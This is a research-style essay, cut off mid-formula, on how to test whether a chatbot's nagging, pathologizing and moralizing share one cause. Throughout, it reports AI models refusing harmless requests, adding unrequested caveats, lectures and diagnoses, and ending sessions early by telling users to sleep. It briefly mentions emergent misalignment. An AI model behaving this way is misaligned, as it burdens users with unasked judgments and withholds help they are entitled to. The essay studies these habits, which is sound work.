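# Testing whether a language model's odd behaviors share one cause

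## What it means for several behaviors to share a cause

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People who use these chatbots often notice several irritating habits together and attribute them to one underlying trait. This is a causal claim, and it is true if one thing produces all the habits, so that changing it changes all of them. That thing is called a common cause. The usual candidate is a latent trait, meaning an unobserved disposition inside the model.

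Suppose a user says they have stayed up late three nights in a row to finish a model railway and have skipped two dinners with friends, then asks how to wire the last signal. One language model explains the wiring and adds: "It's past midnight. Have you eaten? Please go to bed and leave the signal for tomorrow." Another explains it and adds: "Losing sleep over a project while withdrawing from friends can be an early sign of a manic episode." A third adds: "Your friends set those evenings aside for you. A hobby is no excuse for letting people down."

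The first model is nagging. A model nags when it urges the user, unasked, to do something for their own good, and it nags harder when it repeats advice that the user has already heard or declined. (Users' reports of Claude sending them to bed are the familiar case.)

The second is pathologizing, which means treating ordinary experience as a symptom. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, include "over-pathologizing" in an inventory of 53 model traits and describe it as quickly applying clinical labels without enough evidence. Their sample question comes from someone who has cried a lot since a breakup and wonders whether this means clinical depression. They list referring people to professionals too readily as a separate trait, which is a useful distinction. Telling someone to see a doctor about their sleep is nagging, but it becomes pathologizing when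 the reply also names or implies a disorder.

The third is moralizing, which means giving ethical judgment or instruction that the user did not request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and its list of things to avoid includes moralizing at people who have not asked for ethical guidance. The essay *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* repeats this list.

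In June 2026 the programmer Bram Cohen complained in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* that recent Claude models frame everything as an argument, add caveats about things he never said and quibble over wording. His first guess was that they had too many alignment guardrails, which roughly means training against misuse. He suggested that the model assumes users are up to something and that this training "has bled over into everything". A month later, in *I used to love Claude*, Andrew Grush (2026) suspected much the same cause for the preaching, refusals and misread intentions he kept running into.

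Both guesses are reasonable, but neither man tested his. They also disagree about which model is worse. Cohen says the trouble began with Opus 4.7 and finds Opus 4.8 a bit better, while Grush has had few problems with Opus 4.7 and ranks Opus 4.8 among the worst. They may have noticed different habits, in which case the habits may not vary together across models. Cohen also suggests three other causes: a clumsy attempt to make the model less agreeable, training text full of Reddit-style quarrels, and training that favors coding over conversation.

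### Where a chat model's behavior comes from

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and Anthropic's short introduction *The persona selection model* compares the resulting model to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters again, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, until the assistant responds the way they want. Post-training consists largely of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. The model learns from examples by imitating replies written by a person or another model. To learn from rewards, it writes its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring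 kind more likely.

After training, the system prompt also influences the model's behavior. It is text that the developer or operator places before a conversation to instruct the model. It affects only that conversation and does not change the model's parameters.

A model can acquire the same habit in different ways. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to raise each of 24 traits by four methods: a system prompt, eight worked examples in the conversation, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and reward. About nine in ten attempts shifted the intended trait.

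While a model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that differ with every input. Researchers look for traits in these activations. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, average the activations over replies that show a trait, subtract the average over replies that do not, and treat the difference as the trait's direction. If a single disposition causes nagging, pathologizing and moralizing, researchers would hope to find it in the activations.

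Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Claude once refused to help Grush with a short story about aliens and religion, but when he started again with the same prompts, it helped without comment. A behavior is therefore the rate at which a model replies in a certain way, and a single reply isn't enough to establish that rate.

### Three levels at which a cause can be single

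"One cause" may mean one instruction in the context, one internal variable, or one training source. A line in an operator's system prompt, such as "look after the user's wellbeing", might bring out all three habits. A variable in the activations, such as overprotectiveness, might cause them regardless of the prompt. Or they might all come from a single dataset, reward or stage of training. Cohen's guess mixes the last two, since guardrail training is a training source and the assumption that users are up to something is an internal variable.

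Behaviors can share a cause in the training data without sharing one inside the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on transcripts from a help desk whose staff apologize constantly and write dates with the day before the month, and the model picks up both habits. Retraining it without the transcripts would remove both, so the dataset is a common cause, but the model may have no internal mechanism that connects apologies with dates. Something similar could happen with Claude's constitution, which Askell and colleagues write directly shapes Claude's behavior. Its list of faults includes moralizing, needless warnings, condescension and assuming bad intent. Training against such a list could reduce all of these together even if no shared trait produces them.

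A single internal variable can also have several sources. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation could each push the model along these directions. If someone removes one suspect dataset and the model still nags, pathologizes and moralizes, they have ruled out that dataset as the only source but learned little about whether the behaviors share an underlying trait.

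Behaviors can share an instruction without sharing a cause in the activations or the training data. For example, a system prompt can order two unrelated behaviors in consecutive sentences. Experiments on the prompt, the activations and the training data can give different answers that are all correct, so anyone claiming a common cause has to specify which of these levels they mean.

### What a correlation can mean

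The usual evidence for a shared cause is that the behaviors turn up together. Similarly, when both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach examined this inference in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes his slogan: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the exact version. Two events A and B are positively correlated when

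P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Reichenbach's principle is that in this case A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C makes each of them more probable, and it also "screens off" one from the other:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

with the same equation holding when C is absent. Once we know whether C occurred, A tells us nothing further about B.

Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose two leads usually eat together. Suppose their restaurant serves tainted food on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But on a night when both are ill, there is still about a 12% chance that the food was not tainted. The principle is about patterns, and a given instance may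 have another explanation. Similarly, overprotectiveness might link nagging and moralizing in general but play no part in a particular reply that contains both.

For language models, the list of possibilities has to be longer than Reichenbach's because researchers correlate scores that commonly come from a judge model. A judge model is a language model that rates whether, or how strongly, a response shows a behavior. The table uses nagging and moralizing as the example pair, and its last column gives the expected result if someone reduced only the nagging.

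| Explanation | Diagram | Moralizing score after nagging falls |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | nagging ← overprotectiveness → moralizing | stays the same |
| One behavior leads to the other | nagging → moralizing | changes |
| Mutual reinforcement | nagging → moralizing → nagging | changes, and the change feeds back |
| Overlapping definitions | one sentence → nagging score and moralizing score | falls, because some sentences counted twice |
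| A judge that scores them alike | bossy tone → judge → both scores | falls if the tone softens too |
| Coincidence | first cause → nagging; second cause → moralizing | stays the same |

One behavior can lead to another because a model writes a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. After calling late nights a symptom, a model will tend to recommend rest, so pathologizing leads to nagging. The two behaviors can reinforce each other only in a longer conversation. The nagging annoys the user, who answers curtly, and the model treats the curt answer as another symptom and nags more.

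Overlapping definitions produce correlations without any causal connection. The encyclopedia's example is a dartboard where region A lies inside region B, so every dart that hits A also hits B. A real example is emotional containment, a trait in the inventory by Zeng and colleagues. They define it as the ability to stay calm and steady with a distressed user, and their description of its low end mentions moralizing. A model that moralizes more will therefore tend to score lower on containment by definition.

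A judge can fail to distinguish traits even when their definitions are distinct. Cohen showed one of the newer model's replies to an older Claude model, which in his paraphrase found it obnoxious. A judge that scored replies only on that reaction would rate an obnoxious reply high on nagging, pathologizing and moralizing alike. Hunter and colleagues guarded against a related problem by scoring every reference answer on every other trait's scale, then rewriting or replacing the questions that shifted scores on several traits.

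Coincidence is a serious alternative to a shared cause when the evidence is a series of model releases. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate, though neither affects the other and nobody supposes a common cause. Cohen remarks that Claude models have become worse at chatting as they have improved at coding. He may be right that one explains the other, but any two things that have grown from release to release will correlate, and half a dozen releases cannot show why.

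The table's last column assumes the interventionist idea of cause, in which X causes Y if changing X in the right way changes Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle doesn't cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the operator "do" to mark a value that someone sets instead of observing. In this notation, P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading)) equals P(storm).

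Observation alone can leave such questions open even with perfect data. Let g stand for overprotectiveness, p for pathologizing and m for moralizing, with u and v for all other influences. Suppose that

p = ag + u and m = bg + cp + v.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

m = (b + ac)g + (cu + v).

Both versions fit the same observations exactly, but they differ when read as causal claims. In the first, changing pathologizing alone by one unit changes moralizing by c, while in the second it has no effect on moralizing.

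To be made "in the right way", an intervention on X must affect Y only through X and leave Y's other causes alone. A drug trial without a placebo fails this test because being treated may itself help patients. Fine-tuning a model to nag can fail it too, because the training examples also have a tone, a length and a vocabulary, any of which might affect moralizing directly. Hunter and colleagues concede that their own data "never cleanly elicits a single trait".

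As the table shows, even a perfect intervention on nagging would not distinguish a common cause from coincidence. Doing that requires changing the suspected cause itself and observing all the behaviors.

### The persona selection model

The way language models are trained gives a reason to expect common causes, even before running any test. Marks, Lindsey and Olah observe that predicting human writing requires modeling the people in it. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to portray many personas, which are characters with their own bundles of typical behaviors. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection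 model and do not claim to have originated the idea.

It makes a definite prediction about training. Given an input x and a trained output y, the question to ask is "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character in general. Who tells an adult stranger to go to bed? An anxious parent, perhaps, or an officious school nurse, and one can imagine either of them spotting symptoms and delivering lectures as well. If so, rewarding a model for nagging should increase pathologizing and moralizing, even if no training example contains them. (Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code produces a broadly malicious model, in the same way.)

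The prediction also depends on context. If the users in the training examples had asked for bedtime reminders, nagging would be evidence only of an obliging character, and the other two habits should not change. If training simply strengthened whatever words it rewards, there would be no obvious reason to expect this difference.

Some recent results are consistent with this. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories about contrasting characters took on the behavior of whichever character was more like an assistant, even when the trigger came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations. This suggests that a habit can become part of the Assistant's bundle of behaviors merely because a similar character had it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, the rate at which a persona appears in the training domain often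 predicts its rate in other domains, following a simple curve that holds across model families. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) links the spread of a learned behavior to how the persona evoked by the training context compares with the model's default persona.

Changes seem to spread less predictably from one trait to another. If models inherit their bundles of traits from human characters, correlations between traits in people should predict which traits rise together in a fine-tuned model. Hunter and colleagues tested this and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between the predictions and the results. Some traits moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. For example, training for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring toward the user. They call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive, partly because the side effects of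 raising a trait varied with the training method.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much behavior the model explains, and they discuss behavior that no character would plausibly show. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. They trace this to a strong bias toward "no" on yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, and suggest that Haiku was trying, and failing, to portray an Assistant about whom it had learned contradictory things. They may be right, but the bias itself looks like a narrow habit with a narrow cause. Nagging could also be a narrow habit. If training happened to reward replies that end with a comment on the user's health, a model would learn to add one, and it might have no particular tendency to diagnose or preach.

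## Measuring each behavior and ruling out the prompt

If nagging is a narrow habit, it should be possible to change how often a model nags without changing how much it pathologizes or moralizes. Testing this requires a score for each behavior that can change independently of the others. A single rating of how overbearing the model is would not show this, and neither would three ratings that all respond to the same bossy tone. The easiest causal test is then to delete a suspected instruction from the prompt and measure all three behaviors again.

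### Building a test for one behavior

The prompts have to give the model an opportunity to show the behavior. Models rarely tell people to go to bed when answering trivia questions, so a test made up of trivia would make every model look restrained. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral questions but in only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry, so testing it on chemistry alone would have suggested that it doesn't flatter people.

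Each prompt also needs a paired prompt in which the same behavior would be appropriate. Otherwise, a model that never expresses concern for anyone gets a perfect score. The best paired prompt differs from the original by a single addition, as in these variations on the user who stays up late to finish a model railway.

| Behavior | Prompt where it is a fault | Addition that makes it right |
|---|---|---|
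| Nagging | "I've been up late three nights running. How do I wire the last signal?" | "I'm driving the kids six hours at dawn and I keep nodding off." |
| Pathologizing | "I've been up late three nights running and I'm loving it. How do I wire the last signal?" | "I haven't slept at all since Sunday, I'm not tired, and I've spent our savings on track." |
| Moralizing | "I skipped two dinners with friends for this. How do I wire the last signal?" | "Was it wrong of me to skip them?" |

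A nagging model tells both the hobbyist and the driver to go to bed, a considerate one tells only the driver, and an indifferent one tells neither. If a developer reduces nagging and the driver no longer gets a warning, the model has become less attentive, not just less of a nag.

Vennemeyer and colleagues build this comparison into the score. "Great job!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but an engineer may find it patronizing. They estimate the praise in a reply, P, and the praise that the situation warrants, W, which rises as the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. The score depends on the excess:

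excess = max(0, P − W).

Given one reply that people consider excessive and one that they consider appropriate, this method ranks the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. A GPT-5.4 judge without the method does so 70% of the time. The same subtraction would work for nagging, where W would increase with the danger to the user. A reply that gives too little warning would score zero, the same as an appropriate one, so insufficient warnings need a separate score.

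The judge model scores replies using a rubric, a written scale that describes what each score means. For nagging, 0 might mean no unrequested advice about the user's own habits, 50 one piece of such advice, and 100 advice repeated after the user has declined it. The rubric should also list what doesn't count as nagging, such as pleasantries like "Take care!" and naming a disorder, which belongs under the pathologizing score. Vennemeyer and colleagues label replies sentence by sentence, which makes double counting easier to spot, though a sentence like "This looks like mania, so go to bed" would still need to be split because it contains both behaviors.

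People then have to check a sample of the scores without knowing what the judge decided or which model wrote the reply. Raw agreement is misleading when a behavior is rare. If two people each flag 5% of replies at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect agreement. Two members of Vennemeyer's team labeled 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive and reached a kappa of 0.742. Two veteran schoolteachers who had not seen the team's guidelines reached 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the team. People evidently recognize excessive praise but disagree about where it starts. Nagging may divide them more, since some people like being looked after.

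If a model nags in 2% of its replies, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six cases. Oversampling replies that the judge scored high is more efficient, as long as the sample includes enough low-scoring replies to find cases the judge missed.

### Noise, floors and long replies

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated. Scores can vary because the chatbot words its reply differently, the judge words its response differently, or someone has switched to a newer judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines this variation in essay scoring by having every judge in a panel score every essay repeatedly. It also measures severity (a judge's general harshness) and halo (one overall impression influencing several supposedly separate scores). Halo is the greater danger here because it creates false correlations between scores, whereas severity shifts the scores of all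 replies alike.

A judge model can be steady and still miss changes of meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on texts with small edits, some of which changed the meaning and others only the register (roughly, the style or level of formality). The judges scored 0.945 for staying steady but only 0.319 for responding to changes of meaning. They tended to notice when a claim had become broader but miss when it had become firmer. This is worrying for measuring pathologizing, because "this can be a sign of mania" and "this is mania" differ mainly in firmness.

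Floor effects arise because a score can't fall below the bottom of its scale. If a model nags in only 1% of replies, an intervention that halves all its overbearing habits will appear to have spared the nagging. In one analysis, Hunter and colleagues treat a near-zero effect as uninformative if more than half of a trait's starting scores were at most 5 or at least 95 out of 100. They also convert each score s to

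ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101.

This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 1 to 5 counts for about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. Small changes near the floor become easier to see, but so does noise from a judge that wavers between 1 and 5 when scoring a harmless reply. It is safer to write prompts that are more likely to elicit the behavior.

Differences in reply length also create correlations between behaviors. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 2% chance of nagging and, independently, a 2% chance of moralizing. Each behavior will then appear in 18% of ten-sentence replies and 55% of forty-sentence replies. In a collection with equal numbers of both lengths, the two behaviors correlate at about 0.15, only because longer replies give both more chances to appear. Comparing replies of similar length removes this effect.

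A warm tone can also skew the judge's scores. "I'm worried about you" might raise the scores for advice, diagnosis and sermonizing, even though it is none of these. A tester can check for this by rewriting a batch of replies in a curt style, keeping every piece of advice, and seeing whether the scores change.

### The quality check of Hunter and colleagues

A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't pick up neighboring things that it isn't supposed to measure. Testers can check this by scoring replies whose content they have chosen. A reply written only to nag should score high on nagging and near zero on the other two behaviors. Nagging and moralizing scores don't have to be uncorrelated across a model's ordinary replies, because a real common cause would correlate them.

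Hunter and colleagues apply this idea to all 24 of their traits. For every question they generated one reference answer that shows the trait strongly and one that shows little of it, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then ran five stages of checks:

1. Probe: they give the judges plainly irrelevant question-and-answer pairs and verify that no score comes back.
2. Cross-score: they score every reference answer on every other trait's scale, which shows where a test for one trait also registers another.
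3. Filter: they remove questions whose answers differ by more than a set threshold on more than one unintended trait.
4. Revise: a writer model rewrites the removed questions, and they keep the version that leaks least.
5. Replenish: they generate new questions modeled on the survivors until each test is back to its target size.

The final set has 3,683 test questions, at least 100 for each trait. The filter keeps a question that also measures one other trait. That may be reasonable for a broad inventory, but a test of whether nagging and moralizing share a cause needs questions that measure only one of the two.

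Filtering may also hide part of a real connection, because the reference answers come from a model with habits of its own. If that model tends to moralize whenever someone tells it to nag, the filter will remove the questions where this happens most. Finding a connection even after filtering is therefore stronger evidence that it is real.

The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first rates from 0 to 100 whether a response provides any evidence about the trait. Hunter and colleagues discard responses below 50, and the judge scores the rest using the trait's rubric. This evidence gate keeps irrelevant answers from counting as low scores, but it can distort the results for nagging, where the desired behavior is often silence. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 10 nag, 30 explicitly leave the choice to the user and 60 simply answer the question. The nagging rate is 10%, but it rises to 25% if the gate discards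 the 60 plain answers. Testers should therefore tell the judge that silence counts as evidence, and report how many replies pass the gate.

To check the judge, Hunter and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 rescore 1,200 responses, 50 per trait. The two judges made the same gate decision for 98% of the responses. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and from 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits.

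The individual figures matter more. If replies generally score low on narcissism and high on caring about the user, two judges will agree about that even if they can't agree on which replies are the most narcissistic. Disagreement within a trait weakens any correlation that the trait has with others, by a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second).

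If both measures have a reliability of 0.69, a true correlation of 0.50 will be measured as about 0.35. Agreement between judges also can't reveal errors they share, and Hunter and colleagues only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

### Crossing traits with methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to expose shared errors. Researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods and correlate all the results. A real connection between two traits should appear even when the two are measured by different methods.

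Suppose a model's nagging and moralizing are unrelated. A judge model scores both, and a bossy tone raises both scores. People also count the nagging sentences and the moralizing sentences, and tone doesn't affect their counts. Let each judge score be the sum of the behavior (variance 1), the tone (variance 1) and noise (variance 0.5), and let each count be the behavior (variance 1) plus noise (variance 0.6). These are the resulting correlations, with each measure's reliability on the diagonal.

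| | Nagging, judge | Moralizing, judge | Nagging, people | Moralizing, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging, judge | 0.80 | | | |
| Moralizing, judge | 0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| Nagging, people | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.63 | |
| Moralizing, people | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The correlation of 0.40 between the judge's nagging and moralizing scores comes entirely from the judge. Its nagging score is unrelated to the people's moralizing count, and the people's two counts are unrelated to each other. The judge looks more reliable than the people because it reacts to tone the same way every time, so its high reliability doesn't show that the correlation is real. If the behaviors themselves correlated at 0.50, the judge's score for one behavior would correlate at 0.25 with the people's count of the other, and the people's two counts would correlate at 0.31.

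This works only if the methods fail in different ways. If a second judge model replaced the people and reacted to tone just as the first one does, the zeros would become 0.40 and the false correlation would look real. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings of a 300-reply subset as its main standard and treats judge models' ratings of all 2,500 replies as secondary, because the judges may share biases. The paper's multitrait-multimethod matrix is less convincing because it compares two personality questionnaires, and whatever distorts a model's answers to one may also distort its answers to the other.

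### What developers measure

Developers already score some related behaviors before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated audit based on about 1,300 scenarios. Two investigator models each run every scenario, for about 2,600 sessions in all. The investigator plays the user, can write the system prompt and invent the results of tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scores each session on several dozen dimensions, and Anthropic reports the average for each dimension. Anthropic has also used the audit on later models, including Mythos 5.1.

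One group of scores covers inappropriate uncooperative behavior, which consists of refusing requests that are unlikely to do harm, ignoring explicit constraints, and using tools recklessly. None of these would catch nagging, since a model can do the task as asked and then tell the user to go to bed. Character traits are scored separately. Notes by hugobowne in *Automated Behavioral Audit* on the audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, list support for the user's autonomy as one of these traits, and a nagging model should score poorly on it.

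Audits like this are good for spotting broad changes between models but poorly suited to testing whether behaviors share a cause. Averaging over so many scenarios makes a narrow habit hard to detect. If 20 of the 1,300 scenarios involve a tired user, and nagging raises a score from 1 to 10 in all of them, the overall average rises by only 0.14. One judge also scores every dimension of the same session, so its overall impression of the session could easily affect all the scores and make them correlate. Anthropic notes that complaints from people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release did not all match the trends it had measured.

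### Running the tests with and without an instruction

An instruction in the system prompt is the easiest cause to test for, because anyone who controls the prompt can delete it. The tester runs every prompt for all three behaviors several times with the instruction and several times without it, then compares how often each behavior occurs. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's activations.

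Deleting a paragraph also shortens the prompt, so replacing the paragraph with neutral text of similar length makes the result easier to interpret. Each conversation should start afresh, because a model that has already twice told the user to go to bed may do it again just to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

Removing sentences one at a time is also better than removing the whole prompt, because a prompt can both encourage and restrain a behavior. In the September prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude not to name a diagnosis that the user hasn't disclosed, but also to remain "vigilant for any mental health issues". Deleting the whole prompt would remove both instructions, and the two effects could cancel out. In the prompt for an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, in *system prompts*, Anthropic restrains moralizing by telling Claude not to explain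 its refusals, because doing so "comes across as preachy and annoying".

Small samples make it too easy to conclude that an instruction has no effect. Suppose a model nags in 20 of 100 replies with the instruction and in 19 of 100 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +12 percentage points, so the instruction could still account for more than half the nagging. With 2,000 replies in each condition, spread over many prompts, the margin of error shrinks to about ±2.5 percentage points.

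### Claude's sleep reminders

In the spring of 2026, many people suspected that an instruction caused Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed. Hundreds of Reddit users had reported the habit over several months, according to *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Claude often repeated itself, telling one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". It also got the time wrong, and one user said it often told them to rest at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found the reminders thoughtful, while others found them annoying.

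Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behavior a "character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. The posts that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes don't mention a cause. A company can quickly delete a line from a prompt, so the plan to fix the behavior in future models hints that it was learned in training, though a short post is weak evidence.

The outside experts were guessing, and mostly admitted it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought Claude might be repeating a phrase that appeared in similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, suggested that a hidden system prompt might be the cause. He also said Claude might produce closing phrases such as "good night" when its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is nearly full. He added that a definitive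 answer would need further research by Anthropic.

Other outlets were more confident. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) tied the behavior to a built-in wellbeing instruction. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* reported that Anthropic had admitted the behavior came from overzealous safety training. McAllister's quoted posts support neither claim.

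Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps, so anyone can check part of this. The prompt of 16 April 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains nothing about sleep, rest or breaks. It does include instructions to care for the person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation" and, in ambiguous cases, to try to ensure that they are approaching things in a healthy way. Those instructions could plausibly lead a model to give bedtime advice, so Noqta's explanation is a reasonable hypothesis. But in the same prompt Anthropic also tells Claude to finish a task instead of stopping partway.

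The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the April prompt with the previous model's prompt, dated 5 February. By mid-May the complaints already went back months, so a line added in April can't have started them.

That leaves the long-conversation reminder, a block of text that Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message. Anthropic says in the April prompt that the reminder helps Claude remember its instructions over long conversations, but the prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording. The wording in circulation comes from users. feelthebern's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages that users saw in Claude's displayed reasoning. These are instructions to skip flattery, evaluate ideas critically, give honest feedback and watch for signs of mania or psychosis, and none of them mentions sleep.

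These passages match sentences in the published Opus 4.1 prompt word for word, which makes the copy credible. The match doesn't show what the reminder contained in spring 2026, because Anthropic may have changed it by then. If the wording was still similar, the reminder is more likely to have caused the pathologizing than the nagging. Feelthebern mainly objects that users can see the reminder, but also complains that it made Claude suspicious of them and led it to look for symptoms.

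The sleep reminders also appeared before the release of Opus 4.8. In the model's system card, Anthropic lists "telling the user to go to bed" among pilot users' complaints and calls it a "strange recurring issue". This happened in interactive agentic settings, where the model carries out tasks for a user. The published prompts are for the chat apps, so the April prompt may not have been present, although other products can have similar instructions.

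Anthropic groups the habit of telling users to go to bed with hesitation, stopping early and asking unnecessary follow-up questions. Users had mostly taken it for concern about their wellbeing. If Anthropic's grouping is right, "go to bed" is mainly a way of ending the session, and is more like "shall we leave it there?" than like a diagnosis or a lecture. This would fit Derikiants's guess about the context window. It would also mean that the bedtime remarks and the diagnoses could appear together in long conversations for separate reasons, with the added reminder encouraging the diagnoses and the length itself encouraging the bedtime remarks.

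A developer could test much of this, because Anthropic states that updates to its app prompts don't apply to the API, which gives developers direct access to the model. The developer could run the same conversations with no system prompt, with the April prompt, with the April prompt minus its wellbeing passage, and with the users' version of the reminder added. The user could mention that it is 10 a.m. in half the conversations and 2 a.m. in the other half, and each conversation could have a short and a long version. If bedtime advice increases with length regardless of the hour, it is probably a way of closing the conversation. If bedtime advice appears in the app but in none of these tests, the likely cause is something in the app that Anthropic hasn't published.

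If Claude instead keeps telling people to go to bed at the same rate with no system prompt, the instruction isn't necessary for the behavior. The cause is then in the rest of the conversation or in what the model learned during training. But if Anthropic trained Claude on conversations that included a similar prompt, Claude may have learned the habit from them and now show it without the prompt.

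If nagging, pathologizing and moralizing all persisted after the long-conversation reminder was removed, that would not show that they share a latent trait, since three separately learned habits would also persist. If all three disappeared, the reminder would be their common cause at the level of the prompt, whatever happens inside the model. If removing the reminder reduced the diagnoses but left the bedtime advice unchanged, the reminder could not be the common cause of both.

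## Factor analysis of model outputs

If a latent trait produces nagging, pathologizing and moralizing, the three behaviors should rise and fall together wherever its strength varies. Factor analysis builds on this idea by explaining the correlations among many measures with a few unobserved variables, called factors. It also estimates how strongly each measure depends on each factor, which is called the measure's loading on that factor. Psychologists developed the method to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others.

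### What takes the place of people

The data form a table with a column for each behavior and a row for each thing measured. In psychology, the rows are usually people. Researchers who study language models have to choose something else, and that choice determines what a factor can mean.

| Each row is | What differs between rows | What a factor could describe |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | The whole of their training | Habits that developers tend to train in together |
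| A fine-tuned copy of one model | The extra training | Behaviors that training changes together |
| One model with a different system prompt | The instructions | Behaviors that instructions bring out together |
| A conversation | The user, the topic and the length | Behaviors that the same situations provoke |
| A repeated answer to one prompt | Chance in the choice of words | Behaviors that tend to land in the same reply |

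In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), human raters scored language models' conversations about personal and moral topics. Their ratings gave evidence of a general sycophancy factor, so conversations that seem sycophantic in one respect tend to seem so in others. That could happen because some topics invite flattery, even if every model were equally prone to it.

Two behaviors can be correlated across models without being correlated within any of them. Suppose one model nags in 10% of its replies and moralizes in 10%, a second does each in 30%, and a third does each in 50%. The two rates correlate perfectly across the three models. But the habits may still be independent within each model, so that the second model, for example, does both in 9% of its replies (30% of 30%). Pooling equal numbers of replies from all three would then give a correlation of about 0.13, even though no single model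 has one. The correlation across models might come from the developers, since a company that worries about lawsuits may train in both habits separately, while a less worried company trains in neither.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) gives a real example of correlations that differ between and within groups, although its groups are questions instead of models. It reanalyzes experiments in which networks of language models try to agree on the right answer to a question. With Gemma-3n, the share of the network that starts out right correlates with the outcome at 0.852 across different questions, but at only 0.041 across networks working on the same question. The question largely determines both the starting share and the outcome. With GPT-4o-mini, the two correlations are 0.321 and 0.273, so the gap can also be small, and measuring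 it requires calculating the correlation separately at each level.

Pooling models can also hide a pattern. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models chose whether to cooperate while the size of the payoffs varied. Six of the ten correlations between pairs of models' response curves were negative, so the pooled curve was much flatter than a typical model's curve. The claim that Claude nags and moralizes for one reason is about a single model, so testing it requires rows that vary while the model stays the same.

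### The model and a worked example

Factor analysts usually put every measure on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. They then assume that the scores in each row follow

x = Λf + e.

Here x is the list of scores, f is the row's list of values on the factors, and Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings. The last term, e, is what remains of each score, including noise. The factors have variance 1 and don't correlate with each other. The remainders don't correlate with the factors or with one another. It follows that the covariances of the scores are

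Σ = ΛΛ′ + Ψ,

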